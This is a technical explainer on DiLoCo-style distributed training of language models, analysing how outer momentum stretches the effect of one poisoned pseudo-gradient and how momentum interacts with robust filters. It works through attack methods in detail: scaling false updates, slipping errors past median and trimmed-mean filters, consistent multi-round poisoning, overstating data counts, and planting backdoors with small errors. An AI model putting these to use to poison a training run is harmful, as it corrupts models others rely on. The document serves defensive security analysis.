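# Outer momentum and outer learning rate in DiLoCo-style training: how long a poisoned round keeps acting

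## How DiLoCo-style training applies updates, and where a malicious one enters

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) trains a single language model across several clusters of computers connected by slow links. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others after every optimization step, which requires very fast connections and usually a single site. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) let each cluster train alone for 500 steps between exchanges and share only the accumulated change. With eight clusters, their model reached a perplexity (a measure of text-prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a synchronous run on the same amount of compute and data, and communicated 500 times less.

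DiLoCo's clusters communicate rarely, so they can belong to different owners, and one of those owners may send a false contribution. DiLoCo combines the contributions through an optimizer with momentum, which carries part of every past update into the next one, so a false contribution keeps moving the model after the round in which it arrived. Yet momentum is known as an aid to defence in Byzantine-robust learning, the study of training with participants who may send anything. Both views depend on how a single round works.

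### One round

A round begins with W workers (the clusters) holding identical weights w_t.

1. Each worker takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for transformer models, which adapts the step size for each weight separately.
2. Each worker subtracts its final weights from the weights it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient. The order of subtraction matters: optimizers subtract gradients, so a vector that is to play the part of a gradient has to point back towards the start.
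3. The workers average their pseudo-gradients into one vector, s_t.
4. An outer optimizer turns s_t into a change of the shared weights, and every worker starts the next round from the new weights w_(t+1).

The pseudo-gradient is the net change in a worker's parameters over tens or hundreds of training steps. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, the scaling study that followed the original DiLoCo paper, that it is generally not the gradient of any function. Nobody can verify its value without repeating the worker's training.

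Each worker keeps its own AdamW running averages from round to round. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these too, but this tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) still describes a plain average as the typical rule for step 3.

### The outer step

The outer optimizer is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Nesterov momentum. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, a study of this outer step by itself, write it in two lines:

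b_t = μ b_(t−1) + s_t

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(μ b_t + s_t)

Here s_t is the combined pseudo-gradient of round t, and b_t is the momentum buffer, a vector that starts at zero and has one number for each weight in the model. The buffer is a decaying sum of all the combined pseudo-gradients so far, with the latest counted in full, the one before it multiplied by μ, the one before that by μ², and so on. The outer momentum μ is thus the fraction of the buffer that is kept from one round to the next. The outer learning rate η scales the whole step.

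In an example with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, one weight starts the round at 1.000 and the workers bring it down to 0.990 on average, so s_t = 0.010. The buffer already holds 0.040 from earlier rounds. The new buffer is 0.9 × 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.046, and the shared weight falls by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.046 + 0.010), or about 0.036. This is more than three times the workers' average change, and about 0.023 of it came from earlier rounds.

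If the pseudo-gradient stayed the same every round, the step would settle at η/(1−μ) times the pseudo-gradient's size, which is 7 times at these settings. This ratio is the effective outer rate, and it is also the total distance that one unit of pseudo-gradient eventually moves the weights if later pseudo-gradients don't change in response.

Classical momentum moves the weights by η b_t, so the newest pseudo-gradient counts once. In the Nesterov rule above, it counts 1+μ = 1.9 times, and older ones count for a little less than they do in classical momentum. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, name Nesterov momentum as their outer optimizer but print the classical formula, with the sign of the pseudo-gradient reversed and the step added instead of subtracted.

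### Usual settings

The values η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 come from the original paper, which describes the pair as very robust and uses it in all its experiments. The main run had 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, 64,000 steps in all, and started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way.

Charles and colleagues kept μ = 0.9 and a constant outer learning rate, cut H to 30, and searched for the best η among 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. They did not test 0.7, though it lies within that range. They found that the best η hardly depends on model size (from about 335 million parameters up) but rises with the number of workers and with H. This rise surprised them, since workers that train alone for longer drift further apart, which might seem to call for a smaller η. DiLoCo therefore has no single correct η, and 0.7 is best read as the setting for eight workers and long rounds.

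| Work | Workers | H | η | μ | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 8 | 500 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 128 |
| Charles and colleagues | 1 to 8 | 30 | best of 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.9 | varies with model and batch size |
| Acker and colleagues, pretraining | 8 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | not stated |
| Kallusky and colleagues, 300M-parameter run | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 192 |
| Horoi and colleagues, 178M-parameter runs | 8 | 30 | search from 0.5 upwards | search from 0.6 to 0.9 | about 230 |

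The last two round counts come from dividing the total number of inner steps by H. Training runs in experiments of this kind last one or two hundred outer steps, so a disturbance that lasts ten rounds occupies a noticeable part of the run. The effective outer rate in the table varies from 3.2 for the run by Kallusky and colleagues to 7 for the original settings and 8 for Acker and colleagues.

With an outer rate of 1 and no momentum, the new shared weights are the average of the workers' weights. A higher rate overshoots that average. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025), which analyses the wider family of methods that includes DiLoCo, gives theoretical support for outer rates above 1 in some settings and finds a similar role for a "momentum-adjusted" rate.

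### Why the outer optimizer has momentum

Douillard and colleagues compared four outer optimizers and tuned each one. They chose an outer learning rate of η = 0.5 for plain SGD, which has no momentum buffer, and η = 0.3 with μ = 0.9 for SGD with classical momentum. For Nesterov momentum, they chose η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 after also trying μ = 0.8 and 0.95. For Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its past pseudo-gradients, they chose η = 0.3. Nesterov converged best, and the team hypothesized that this was because its correction suits pseudo-gradients spanning hundreds of steps. Plain SGD and Adam did poorly, and Adam was unstable until the team raised its stabilizing constant ε to 0.1. These settings are now dated, since the team tuned them in 2023 on a model of 150 million parameters. They published the comparison as curves, without a table of final losses.

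Later work gives stronger evidence for momentum. Kallusky and colleagues ran the outer step on a single worker, with nothing to average. DiLoCo did best in this setup, and they attribute most of its strength to Nesterov momentum on the pseudo-gradient. They report that ordinary AdamW needs 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Charles and colleagues also found that one-worker DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at every model size they tried, though by small margins (0.4 per cent of the loss at 2.4 billion parameters).

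There are two exceptions. Horoi and colleagues replaced the average with Iso-C, a rule from the literature on merging finetuned models that evens out the strength of the different directions in the combined update. Without any momentum, this beat standard DiLoCo, though their final method adds Nesterov momentum. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) studied runs in which pseudo-gradients arrive late. The recipe of η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 diverged at both 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and setting μ to zero stopped the divergence. These runs had no attacker; they diverged because momentum compounded the out-of-date content in the pseudo-gradients.

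Turning off outer momentum for security usually makes training less efficient, though how much less depends on the aggregation rule and on how promptly workers send their updates.

### Where a false pseudo-gradient enters

Suppose one of the W workers is Byzantine, meaning that through fault or malice it may send anything. It does not have to train, because the other workers receive only the vector it submits at the end of the round, which has one entry per model weight.

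Under plain averaging, each of W workers has a 1/W share in the result, so a worker can shift the average by an error e by adding W·e to an honest pseudo-gradient. With eight workers, it adds eight times the intended error. The standard recipe doesn't limit the size of this addition. Charles and colleagues clip the inner gradients to a norm of 1 for stability but leave the outer ones unclipped. Each worker clips its own inner gradients, so a malicious one can skip that step. Where the workers' shares of the data differ in kind, Douillard and colleagues weight each pseudo-gradient by the number of examples behind it, so a worker that could misreport that number would gain influence without sending anything conspicuous.

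A filter between the workers and the outer optimizer may remove most of the false contribution. Only the error e that remains in the combined pseudo-gradient affects the rest of training, and a round with such an error is a poisoned round. The outer optimizer then receives s_t + e instead of s_t. At the usual settings, this immediately moves the shared weights by an extra 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times e. It also adds e to the momentum buffer, and nine-tenths of that carries over into the next round. Every honest worker starts that round from the displaced weights.

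Pseudo-gradients are harder to guard than other parts of a distributed run because no correct copy exists in advance to check them against. CrowdGPT, by contrast, publishes checksums for the initial weights that its client software loads, so anyone can confirm that a copy of those weights is genuine.

Momentum affects an attack in one round differently from an attack in every round. In an open run, a participant can join, send one false pseudo-gradient and leave. After that, the momentum buffer is the only part of the outer optimizer that still carries the participant's influence. A persistent attacker sends an error each round, and the buffer accumulates errors that point the same way and partly cancels those that do not. The persistent attacker can do more harm in total but leaves a longer record for a defender to examine.

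Attacks also differ in aim. Some do general damage, making the model worse at everything or stopping training from converging, and this shows up in the validation loss that operators already watch. Others plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. For example, a model might write sound code except when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The error that plants a backdoor can be small and barely change the validation loss. Recovery of the loss after general damage is therefore little evidence that training would also remove a backdoor.

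Strangers already help train large models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with participants who needed no approval, although its outer step has no momentum. According to *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, the Pluralis protocol ran the training of an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 across thousands of GPUs, ranging from high-end machines to gaming hardware. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run that did use DiLoCo, admitted only approved contributors. Approval lowers the risk, but an approved machine can still malfunction or be taken over by an attacker. Neither Covenant-72B nor INTELLECT-1 combined anonymous workers with an outer momentum buffer, so the threat to that combination is currently inferred from what is known about each part separately.

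### Filters

One large enough value can move an average by any amount. A robust aggregator, or filter, replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the workers for each weight separately. As long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the result stays within the range of the honest values. However, the median discards most of the information in the other pseudo-gradients.

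The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately. It drops a fixed number of the highest values and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest. It keeps more of the information from honest workers than the median does, but the operator has to guess beforehand how many workers might be malicious.

If seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single weight, their mean is about 1.01. If an eighth worker sends 100, the mean jumps to 13.4. The median is 1.05, and so is the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end, so either filter cuts the error from more than 12 to less than 0.04. But the attacker can cause the same error under either filter by sending 1.2, which an honest worker also sent and no outlier test would flag. If the attacker chooses the direction of the error for each of billions of weights, these small errors can add up to a change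 the attacker intended.

Such errors can grow larger when honest workers disagree more. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives a convergence bound with a floor of 4κζ that further training does not remove, where ζ measures how much the honest workers' data differ and κ reflects how the share of Byzantine workers affects the aggregator. DiLoCo's workers can disagree considerably. Douillard and colleagues found that with differently distributed data, the pseudo-gradients became less similar as the number of workers grew, and the length of their average shrank in proportion to one over the square root of that number, as expected for vectors nearly at right angles. With eight such vectors of equal length, the average is only about 0.35 times as long as each vector, while each worker contributes 0.125 times its own vector's length. One Byzantine worker with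 a pseudo-gradient of ordinary length can then supply a component about a third as large as the entire average.

### Two places for momentum

Momentum can be applied before or after the filter. With worker-side momentum, each worker i keeps a buffer of its own updates, m_t^(i) = β m_(t−1)^(i) + g_t^(i), and sends that buffer to the filter. Here g is the worker's newest gradient and β has the same role as μ. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* uses this arrangement and applies a robust aggregator to all the workers' momentum vectors. With server-side momentum, the workers send their fresh updates, the filter combines them into s_t, and the server then adds s_t to a single shared buffer.

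DiLoCo's outer momentum is server-side in the sense that its buffer accumulates combined pseudo-gradients, with or without a central server. Douillard and colleagues ran the outer step on a central server, while Charles and colleagues implemented it with an all-reduce, an operation that gives every participant the same combined result without a central machine.

The momentum inside AdamW does not change this, even though each worker keeps it from round to round. At the usual decay of 0.9 per inner step, about 4 per cent of the momentum from the start of a round is left after 30 steps, and practically none after 500. Any filter is applied to the displacement over the whole round. An honest worker's buffer contains only its own gradients, so with worker-side momentum a false vector must pass the filter again each time it is to have an effect. In DiLoCo, whatever passes the filter once enters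 the shared buffer and is not filtered again.

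## The case that outer momentum amplifies a poisoned round

The case against outer momentum depends on how long an error stays in the shared buffer and how far it moves the weights in that time. The calculation assumes that honest workers later send the same pseudo-gradients they would have sent without the attack. This assumption favours the attacker, and is most accurate for a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest data, because nothing in that data pushes the weights back.

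### What one error does

Suppose an error e enters the combined pseudo-gradient in only one round. The outer step is a weighted sum of pseudo-gradients, so the part due to e can be separated from the rest.

1. In the poisoned round, the buffer gains e. The outer step is η(μb + s), so it gains η(μe + e) = η(1+μ)e.
2. One round later, the buffer has kept μe of the error, and no fresh error arrives. The step gains η·μ·μe = ημ²e.
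3. In the k-th round after the poisoned one, the buffer holds μ^k e, and the step gains ημ^(k+1) e.
4. Over all rounds, the pushes add up to η(1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + …)e = ηe/(1−μ).

The total is the effective outer rate times the error. (The optimizer subtracts its steps, so every push points against e, but only the size matters here.)

At η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the three rounds after the initial push of 1.33e add 0.57e, 0.51e and 0.46e. The total approaches 7e, so 81 per cent of it comes after the poisoned round. Counting the poisoned round as the first, half of the total has arrived by the sixth round and 90 per cent by the twenty-first. With H = 500, those rounds come 2,500 and 10,000 inner steps after the poisoned one, so a single bad round would disturb nearly a sixth of the original DiLoCo run's 64,000 inner steps. With the 30 inner steps per round that Charles and colleagues used, twenty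 rounds take only 600 inner steps.

The error remains in the momentum buffer after the attacker is expelled. If the operator bars the worker immediately after the poisoned step, the buffer will still move the model by a total of 5.67e. Ten rounds later, about 2e of that is still to come, which is more than the poisoned round itself delivered. The effect is cut short only if training ends or someone alters the buffer directly. An error in the last round of a run therefore has less than a fifth of its possible effect, unless someone later resumes training from a checkpoint that includes the buffer.

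A poisoned round's effect fades much sooner when momentum is lower. Kallusky and colleagues searched values of μ from 0.25 to 0.75 for their smaller models, so the middle rows below are close to settings used in practice.

| η | μ | Push in the poisoned round | Total push | Share arriving later | Rounds until half | Rounds until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.33e | 7e | 81% | 6 | 21 |
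| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.4e | 3.2e | 56% | 2 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.05e | 1.4e | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7e | 0.7e | 0% | 1 | 1 |

At μ = 0.5, three quarters of the push arrives at once, and the twenty-one rounds fall to three (both counts include the poisoned round), or 1,000 inner steps after the poisoned update. The total push falls to a fifth of its value at μ = 0.9, but so does the effective outer rate for honest pseudo-gradients. Keeping the effective rate at 7 with μ = 0.5 would require raising η to 3.5, and the poisoned round would then deliver 5.25e immediately.

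### Amplified compared with what

Whether 7e counts as amplification depends on what would have happened otherwise.

If η stays at 0.7 and momentum is removed, the error moves the weights once, by 0.7e. With momentum, the total movement is ten times as large at μ = 0.9, and 1/(1−μ) times as large in general. The claim that momentum amplifies attacks rests on this comparison. It suits a security review, in which someone takes an existing recipe and asks what difference one component makes. But the run without momentum is also much slower, because its honest pseudo-gradients lose nine tenths of their eventual effect too.

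If the effective outer rate is instead kept at 7 by setting η = 7 with no momentum, the whole 7e arrives in the poisoned round. Compared with that setup, momentum adds nothing to the total and delays four fifths of it. Work on Byzantine-robust learning often uses notation that keeps the total fixed in this way. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) defines each client's momentum as an average, m_t = αm_(t−1) + (1−α)g_t. The weights on past gradients add up to one for any α, so more momentum spreads the same total over more rounds. DiLoCo's buffer has no factor of 1−μ, so raising μ raises the total. People who agree on the algebra can therefore still disagree about whether momentum amplifies a poisoned round, because they have different formulas in mind.

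*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* gives some theoretical support for holding the effective rate fixed. For classical momentum, convex objectives and identically distributed data, it proves convergence under a limit on η/(1−μ), while its theorem without momentum limits η. Settings with the same effective rate aren't fully equivalent, because the upper bound on the remaining error also contains a noise term that grows with μ even when that rate is fixed.

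In practice, an outer rate of 7 without momentum may not train a model at all. Suppose the loss is quadratic and, in one direction, the workers cover a fraction r of the distance to the minimum in each round. A plain outer step then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηr, so with η = 7 the distance grows every round once r exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Nesterov momentum with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 converges in the same example even when the workers cover the whole distance. An operator who gives up momentum will therefore not move to η = 7. Douillard and colleagues settled on 0.5 when they tuned plain SGD as the outer optimizer. The total push from one error is fourteen times larger with the tuned Nesterov recipe than with the tuned SGD recipe.

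Momentum enlarges the honest updates by the same factor as the error, so the overall ratio of malicious to honest movement doesn't change. Within the poisoned round, momentum lowers that ratio. If the honest pseudo-gradient is a constant s, each outer step is 7s and the error adds 1.33e, which gives a ratio of 0.19 e/s, compared with e/s without momentum. The buffer makes up the difference by repeating the error in later rounds. People who regard momentum as neutral measure damage against the progress that training makes in the same period.

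Which of these comparisons to use depends on how often the attacker can act. At η = 0.7, a run without momentum needs ten times as many rounds to move the weights a given distance. An attacker who poisons one round in every hundred therefore poisons ten times as many rounds without momentum, but each does a tenth as much harm. The total harm is the same either way, so it is misleading to say that momentum amplifies it. An attacker who can poison only one round in total does ten times as much harm with momentum, and "amplify" is a fair word for that case.

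### An attacker in every round

A worker that stays in the run can add the same error e every round. The pushes from successive rounds overlap, so the step in the n-th poisoned round contains e · η(1 − μ^(n+1))/(1 − μ). At the usual settings this starts at 1.33e, passes half of its final value in the sixth round and levels off at 7e. The accumulated push is 33e after ten rounds and 294e after fifty, compared with 7e and 35e for the same η without momentum. The ratio of the accumulated push with momentum to the push without it rises from 1.9 in the first round towards ten.

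A long campaign also builds the momentum buffer up toward 10e. If the attacker stops or the operator expels it at that point, the buffer will still push the model by a total of about 57e, equal to roughly eight more rounds of the attack at full strength.

All of this depends on the errors pointing the same way. If the attacker sends e in one round and −e in the next, each outer step contains an error of about 1.03e, and consecutive steps cancel. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found this pattern in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data. In earlier attacks, the malicious clients agreed within a round, but their direction changed between rounds. Defences weakened the effect of each round, and what remained largely cancelled. When the malicious updates stayed consistent across rounds,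 the small remainders added up. An attack built on this finding defeated eight published defences on five benchmark datasets.

Xie and colleagues' server adds the aggregated update directly to the model, without momentum. The accumulation they observed therefore happens in the weights, which are a running sum of every update, and removing outer momentum would not stop it.

Momentum does make consistency matter more within any one step. Suppose the honest pseudo-gradients are as long as e but point in unrelated directions from round to round. At the usual settings, their combined contribution to a step is about 1.9 times the length of one pseudo-gradient, because they partly cancel in the buffer, while a constant error contributes 7 times its length. Relative to the honest contribution, the error is therefore 3.8 times larger than it would be without momentum. Over a long run this advantage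 disappears, because the weights add up all the steps, and the unrelated directions average out with or without momentum. Real pseudo-gradients lie somewhere between the constant s of the earlier example and these unrelated ones.

The finding matters most for an attacker who appears only once. Without momentum, such an attacker gets one push, but with momentum the buffer repeats that push in exactly the same direction round after round. Xie and colleagues could otherwise get this consistency only by having malicious clients return. At equal η, one poisoned round with μ = 0.9 eventually moves the weights as far as ten consistent poisoned rounds with μ = 0, and the attacker has to get past the filter only once instead of ten times. This is the best argument that outer momentum creates a risk of its own and doesn't merely rescale training.

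### Workers that change sides

Most theory on Byzantine-robust learning assumes that the same workers stay malicious throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) drops this assumption. Workers may switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour because of intermittent faults, participants joining and leaving, or an attacker trying to avoid detection.

The analysis by Dorfman and colleagues supports both cases. A defence against a fixed set of Byzantine workers needs some memory of earlier rounds, which is the core of the opposing case. But when workers switch between Byzantine and honest behaviour, the same memory becomes a liability, because a worker that has turned honest may still send vectors shaped by its earlier misbehaviour for as long as the memory lasts. The standard worker-side method has a memory of about √T rounds in a run of T rounds, ignoring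 logarithmic factors. For the 128 rounds of the original DiLoCo run, that is about 11 rounds, close to the outer buffer's characteristic memory of 1/(1−μ) = 10 rounds. The constants in the theory are loose, so the match is only rough, but it places DiLoCo's usual memory in the range that concerned Dorfman and colleagues.

DynaBRO shortens the memory to about log T rounds on average by using extra samples instead of a long history. In each round it draws a random sample size, usually small and occasionally large. The workers compute gradients on batches of different sizes, and the server filters each group and combines the results into an estimate with little bias. A further check discards estimates that a recent switch may have corrupted. This requires more gradient computation by a logarithmic factor. Training converges almost as fast as it would if workers never switched sides, as long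 as they switch in no more than about √T rounds. Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of rounds with switches. An older method, SafeguardSGD, clears its records at set intervals, so it handles only switches that fall between two intervals.

This work supports the case against outer momentum by analogy. Its history belongs mostly to individual workers and has to pass the filter again in every round, whereas the content of DiLoCo's shared buffer does not. On that point DiLoCo is worse off than the systems Dorfman and colleagues analysed. However, their theory concerns workers that draw on the same data and send gradients, not the net result of 500 steps, and their experiments were on image classification.

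### Late updates as accidental errors

Honest workers can also send wrong pseudo-gradients by sending them late. In asynchronous training, the server applies each worker's contribution as soon as it arrives. By then, other workers may have changed the shared weights, making the contribution stale because it was computed from an older version of them. The difference between the stale pseudo-gradient and a fresh one acts as an unintended error e.

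Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, using four workers of different speeds and a model of 20 million parameters. Without outer momentum, asynchronous training reached a better perplexity than synchronous training. With Nesterov momentum, synchronous DiLoCo reached 41.35 and the asynchronous version 44.27, which was worse than a single worker with a fourfold batch size (42.47).

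Ordinary staleness was only part of the explanation. When all four workers ran at the same speed and reported together, the asynchronous version still ended at 44.27. The server was still applying the four contributions one after another instead of averaging them. If all four are the same vector g, averaging them and taking one Nesterov step at μ = 0.9 moves the weights by 1.9ηg. Applying them in four successive steps moves the weights by 12.1ηg, because momentum carries part of each contribution into later steps. Without momentum, the weights would move by ηg and 4ηg, so momentum raises the ratio from 4 to 6.4. Liu and colleagues note that lowering the learning rate is not a simple fix for the imbalance.

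They tried several existing remedies. Scaling down stale contributions helped slightly, and discarding the stalest ones hardly helped. Collecting contributions in a queue and averaging them before each Nesterov step closed much of the gap but made early training unstable. Their own proposal, delayed Nesterov, separates the fast and slow parts of the update:

1. When a contribution arrives, the server applies 1/N of it as a plain step, where N is a fixed number of contributions.
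2. It also adds the contribution to a running total and leaves the momentum buffer alone.
3. After every N contributions, it adds the average of the running total to the buffer and takes one step that includes momentum.

Combining this with a rule that gives slower workers fewer inner steps lowered perplexity to between 41.09 and 41.27, depending on how much the workers' speeds differed. These results matched synchronous DiLoCo.

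Delayed Nesterov stops honest contributions from compounding one another too quickly, but it would not protect a run from a malicious one, because momentum still carries each contribution into many later steps. If one worker adds a false vector v, the plain step applies ηv/N, and the later momentum steps add ηv/N times μ, μ², μ³ and so on. The total is η/(1−μ) times v/N. When N equals the number of workers, v has the same total effect in synchronous DiLoCo under plain averaging.

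Longer delays do more damage. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, the published DiLoCo recipe ended with a loss of 8.0 on a 25-million-parameter model when updates arrived on time, 85 when they arrived four rounds late, and 488 when they arrived sixteen rounds late. Random guessing gives about 10.8, and Delayed Nesterov stayed below that at every delay in the same test. At 1 billion parameters and a delay of eight rounds, the best run without momentum reached 7.56, compared with 241 for the published recipe. But the run without momentum used η = 0.1, an effective outer rate seventy times lower, so the comparison can't separate the effect of momentum from that of a much smaller total step. The runs were also short, with eight inner steps per round, and the paper proposes a competing optimizer.

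The evidence on lateness doesn't add up to a case for dropping momentum. Nesterov was still the best outer optimizer that Liu and colleagues tried in asynchronous training, and they left the precise cause of the trouble open. Google's more recent system also keeps it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a design in which a central synchronizer takes the usual Nesterov step without waiting for every worker. It deals with lateness before the outer optimizer:

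- It proceeds once a minimum number of workers has reported, and by default that number is one.
- It uses idle network time as a grace window in which others can still join.
- It gives more weight to workers that have processed more data.
- It averages the lengths and the directions of the pseudo-gradients separately.

The grace window matters a great deal. On hardware of mixed speeds, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks when the synchronizer waited for all eight workers. The average fell to 51.4 with a minimum of one worker and no grace window. Adding the window raised it to 55.3.

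These measures address broken hardware, and the team simulated chip failures, not attackers. Some of them would make an attacker's work easier. If only one worker has reported, a median or trimmed mean has no other pseudo-gradients to compare with that worker's, so it enters the momentum buffer unchecked. A worker would also gain more by overstating its amount of data than under DiLoCo's original weighting by number of examples, because for a given number of steps, its weight now grows with the square of the reported count.

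The delay experiments show that outer momentum can make training diverge even without an attacker. Every update in those experiments is late, including the corrections, so the model repeatedly overshoots. After a single poisoned round in synchronous DiLoCo, the next pseudo-gradients are computed from the displaced weights, so they can correct the error without that delay. The delay results are therefore better evidence about a persistent disturbance than about a single poisoned round.

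### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a single DiLoCo round and varies the outer momentum. The 7e figure is calculated under an assumption, not measured.

The closest work is the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues, which uses a robust aggregator against Byzantine clients and momentum on both the clients and the server. Each client sends an averaged momentum of clipped gradients. The server mixes a fraction β of its previous output into every client's vector, applies the aggregator, adds random noise to protect the clients' privacy and takes a step. Although the server's momentum enters before aggregation, an aggregator such as the coordinate-wise median leaves it unchanged, much as in DiLoCo, because adding the same vector to every input shifts the median by that vector.

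Xiang and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex objectives, this algorithm achieves the best possible order of error under attack. A defence can therefore work with momentum on the server, at least when the clients also keep momentum and clip their gradients. But the result can't be used to test the tenfold figure, because the server's momentum is also an average, with weights β and 1−β, so setting β to zero doesn't change the total push from one error.

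A direct test would have to vary momentum in two ways. One set of runs would hold η at 0.7 and vary μ from 0 to 0.9 across runs. Another would vary μ over the same range but adjust η to keep the effective outer rate constant, as far as training remains stable. Every run would have the same small error added to its combined pseudo-gradient in the same round, and would be paired with an identical run without the error. The distance between the paired runs after 1, 6 and 21 rounds could then be compared with the predicted 19, 52 and 90 per cent of the total, and any shortfall would measure how much honest training had corrected.

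## The case that momentum makes Byzantine defences stronger

Researchers in Byzantine-robust learning adopted momentum to fix a weakness in their filters, and most consider it a protection. Nearly all their methods apply momentum to gradients on each worker, so the results may not carry over to DiLoCo's outer momentum buffer.

### Errors that fit inside the noise

Honest workers send different vectors because each computes its gradient on a small random batch. An attacker can keep an error within this spread, so that the false vector looks like one from an honest worker with an unusual batch.

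Suppose that for one weight the honest gradients have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An error of −0.05 is half a standard deviation, too small for an outlier test to flag. If an error of that size reaches the combined gradient, the result is −0.04 instead of 0.01, and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The attack works because the spread is large compared with the mean. Guarantees for filters therefore often require the ratio of the honest variance to the squared mean, which is 100 in this example, to stay below some limit.

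Repetition also helps the attacker. An error of half a standard deviation, repeated over 100 rounds, adds up to 50 standard deviations, while an honest worker's random deviations partly cancel and typically add up to about 10. A filter that treats every round separately computes neither total. The consistent attack of Xie and colleagues relied on the same accumulation.

Averaging each worker's vectors over time makes the attacker's error easier to detect. After 100 rounds, the noise in an honest worker's average is a tenth of the noise in a single gradient. The attacker's average still contains the whole error, so it now lies five standard deviations from the honest mean. The attacker can shrink the error to stay hidden, but then it does less damage.

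### Worker-side momentum and the spread

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault developed this idea in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020). In their method, each worker keeps its own momentum, and the server filters what the workers send and takes a plain step with the result. If the server used plain averaging instead, keeping the momentum on the workers or on the server would give the same result, because an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. This is not true of the median and most other robust filters.

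In the ideal case, a worker's gradient is a constant vector G plus random noise that has variance σ² and is independent from one round to the next. Here μ is the momentum coefficient of the worker's own buffer.

1. After many rounds, the buffer holds g_t + μg_(t−1) + μ²g_(t−2) + …
2. The steady parts all point the same way and add up to G/(1−μ). The squared mean therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1−μ)².
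3. Independent noise adds by variance, which gives σ²(1 + μ² + μ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−μ²).
4. The ratio of variance to squared mean is then σ²/|G|² times (1−μ)²/(1−μ²), and the last factor simplifies to (1−μ)/(1+μ).

At μ = 0.9, the variance rises about fivefold and the squared mean a hundredfold, so their ratio falls to 1/19 of its former value, from 100 to 5.3 in the example above. An error of half a standard deviation falls from five times the mean to 1.15 times the mean. At μ = 0.99, it would be about a third of the mean, too small to reverse the direction of the step.

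| μ | Variance grows by | Squared mean grows by | Ratio after 10 rounds | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 100 | 1/9 | 1/19 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10,000 | 1/10 | 1/199 |

The benefit takes time to build up. After ten rounds, momentum has only ten independent gradients to average, so even a very long memory can't reduce the ratio below a tenth.

Real gradients also change as the weights move. If the mean gradients keep roughly the same length, their squared lengths add to the buffer's squared mean at the same rate as the noise adds to its variance, so these terms leave the ratio unchanged. Any improvement has to come from the inner products between mean gradients of different rounds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the weighted sum of these products the straightness of the trajectory. When it is positive, momentum lowers the ratio, and a straighter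 path lowers it more.

The condition fails when successive gradients point against each other, which happens when the steps are too long for the curvature of the loss and the weights bounce from one side of a valley to the other. The sum is then negative, and momentum cancels more of the useful part of the gradient than of the noise. In the extreme case, G reverses in every round and the ratio rises by a factor of (1+μ)/(1−μ), which is 19 at μ = 0.9. Whether worker-side momentum helps a filter therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

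### What the experiments found

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the method on two image-recognition tasks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They tested 88 settings, covering two attacks and three filters, and ran each setting five times, for a total of 440 runs. They report in the introduction that momentum at the workers cut the loss of accuracy elevenfold. They don't repeat that figure in the results section, where they report accuracy gains of 5 to 50 per cent, so the range is the safer summary.

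The team also checked whether the ratio met the filters' formal condition during training. In 394 of the 400 attacked runs, it never did. The filters were therefore working outside their guarantees in almost every run, so the gains are an empirical result. The derivation explains why momentum should help, but it can't show that the ratio ever fell far enough for the guarantees to apply.

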